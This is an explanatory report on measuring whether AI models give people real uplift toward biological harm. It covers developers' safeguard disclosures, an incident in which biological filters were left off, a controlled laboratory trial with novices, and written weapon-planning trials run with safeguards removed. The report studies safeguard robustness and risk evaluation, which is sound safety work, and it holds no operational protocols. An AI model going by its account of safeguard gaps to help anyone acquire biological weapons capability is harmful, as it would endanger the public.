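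Once a developer stops arguing that its model lacks a dangerous ability, public safety depends on whether its safeguards work. Companies have published very different amounts about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared four developers. It credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information on the subject. xAI said it had installed filters against weapons-related misuse but did not explain what they were or how well they worked.

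The Next Web reports that Anthropic had left its biological filters off for 133 million conversations with contractors. When Anthropic discovered this, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors and other affected users had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people who were deliberately testing the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it think that other, undiscovered failures of this kind were more likely.

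## Controlled trials of what high-scoring models let people do

A beginner using a model that outscores virologists on VCT might still fail in the laboratory, because they don't know what to ask or because they handle the cells clumsily. No question set can show whether this happens, even if models still have room to improve on it, because answering questions involves no laboratory work. In an uplift trial, researchers measure this directly by randomly assigning people to work with a model or with only ordinary tools such as web search.

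Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model gave no help. They also want a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether people improve its answers or make them worse. In their view, existing trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

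### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them had four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off.

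The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The core tasks were cell culture, DNA assembly (molecular cloning) and virus production, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three.

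The single-task success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The last column is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
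| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

Five people with only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and people with models also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 62.5%). This result is only suggestive, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

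Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting the correct materials. For 21 of these steps (Active Site counts 16 of 17), all but the final step of cloning, the group with AI models had a higher completion rate than the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the earlier steps to reach a later one, so an early lead tends to persist. A statistical model of how far each person got gave an 81% to 96% probability that the AI models helped, depending on the task.

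### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people finished, so the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

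The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, but good evidence against a much larger effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. The trial's interval ends at 2.62, which excludes a fivefold gain; a gain that large would have meant that about a third of the group with models finished. They also recommend that researchers who want to claim safety test whether an effect falls within limits set in advance, since "no significant difference" can simply mean that the sample was too small.

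Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the data fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

### The same models' scores on tests

The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of cloning questions. One of the models, o3, scored about twice the virologists' average on VCT. Someone who knew only these scores would probably have expected the models to help much more in the laboratory, and people did expect that.

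In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small to be sure that virologists really forecast worse.

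The trial results differ most from the benchmark scores on cloning. Models had scored above the human baseline on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, but cloning was the only task in which people with models succeeded less often than people without them. The two match more closely on early steps, such as finding a procedure and getting started, where a model mostly has to supply information.

### Why the models helped so little

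Hong and colleagues suggest that written advice can't easily convey skills such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which should have been among the hardest tasks if hands-on skill were the main barrier. Anthropic saw a similar result in a 2024 pilot of basic laboratory procedures, in which all eight participants did surprisingly well, with or without a model, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

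*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the participants' notebooks and conversations, found a different problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working with others at SecureBio and RAND, looked at how the group with models had chosen pieces of DNA for the cloning task. This step needs only a computer and requires no hands-on skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choice. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four others used the right pieces with the wrong method.

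That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have completed the task, twice the actual rate. The estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure happened at the planning stage, before laboratory skills could matter, and in the conversations the models often gave wrong advice.

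A model can outscore experts and still give a lot of wrong advice. If 10% to 20% of VCT's questions are faulty, o3 solved only about half of the sound ones. Because VCT gives no partial credit, some of o3's failures would have been good answers with a single wrong statement. But a beginner may spend a week acting on a bad suggestion that a virologist would often recognise. For a beginner, how far a model falls below the effective ceiling may therefore matter as much as how far it beats the experts.

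Users also fail to make full use of a model's abilities. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues shows this more clearly than the laboratory trial, because amateurs and models answered the same questions. Overall, amateurs with models were about four times as accurate as amateurs without them, but did worse than the models alone. On VCT, they scored well below o3 alone, even though o3 was one of the models they could use. Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends both on a model's ability and on how well people can work with it.

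In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Participants who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that more use wouldn't have helped. The estimate was very imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

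The models have improved since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. A new trial might find a larger benefit even if its participants were no better at using models. However, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction after learning the 2025 results was that the group with models would have a completion rate of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models before and may have overcorrected.

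Newer tests suggest that some of the gap between answering questions and doing the work remains. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often knew enough to make a better choice. The scores may somewhat understate the agents' ability, since a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one.

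OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also cautions that older tests often use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory data. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) is built around practical work, but it checks models' cloning plans in a simulator, which can't reproduce every way in which materials, handling and reactions vary.

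Of the possible explanations for the cloning result, wrong advice has the most direct evidence. The small sample explains why the trial couldn't confirm a modest benefit, but not why it found no large one. A lack of hands-on skill surely contributed, since more than half of the people with a workable cloning plan still failed, but it explains less than the main result first suggested.

### Trials of written plans

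Anthropic's trials have found larger effects, but they tested only written plans. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. An experiment with a similar design in 2023 had found no significant difference, which suggests that the effect can become large within two years as models improve.

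Anthropic's later trials used biologists with doctoral-level training.

| Model | Participants | Written task | Score relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Novices | Plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Doctoral-level biologists | Procedure for reconstructing a virus | 1.97 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 doctoral-level biologists | Plans for a catastrophic biological scenario | 1.73 times (0.64 against 0.37) |

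The ratio fell as the models improved, but this doesn't mean that newer models help less, because the participants and tasks also changed. Biologists score higher without help than novices do, which lowers the maximum possible ratio. If the internet group earns 0.37 of the available points, even a perfect plan gives a ratio of only 2.7. If a developer sets its threshold at a fivefold gain, no model can reach it, however dangerous, when the internet group earns more than a fifth of the points.

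Reporting how much of the remaining gap to full marks the model closed would be more informative. Mythos Preview closed 0.27 of 0.63, or 43%. The graders still judged none of the plans fully viable.

The written trials and the laboratory trial conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they score mistakes differently. A grader gives points for each correct part of a written plan, but in the laboratory one bad step can ruin an experiment even if every other step is correct.

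| Share of steps that are right | Chance that the whole procedure works |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

When a person's score rises from 80% to 90%, their chance of success triples, and it more than doubles again when the score reaches 98%. A small increase near the top of a grading list can therefore hide a large practical gain, as it can on a question set near its ceiling. A failure matters less in real laboratory work than in this example, since people can learn from it and Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts. But the example shows why laboratory success could stay low for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

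Grading rubrics, like answer keys, can contain errors. If graders mark down sound but unusual plans, even an excellent team can't get full marks.

### Trials take longer than model releases

The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its authors (METR, 2026). The estimated costs of VCT and LAB-Bench were $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28. The trial's paper appeared six months after the last session, in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6.

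METR's post proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using question sets to test the models released in between. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a serious risk, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project, which made the work easier. But participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for advice, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might take a year. A trial of whether models help teams of experts design something new would be even harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

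Because trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of past trials to predict uplift from a new model's benchmark scores. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a set level. Very few trials are available so far to estimate the relationship between scores and uplift, and the method requires tests on which models still score below the ceiling. If two models both score at the ceiling of every test in the formula, the formula predicts the same uplift for both, even if one would help a beginner far more.
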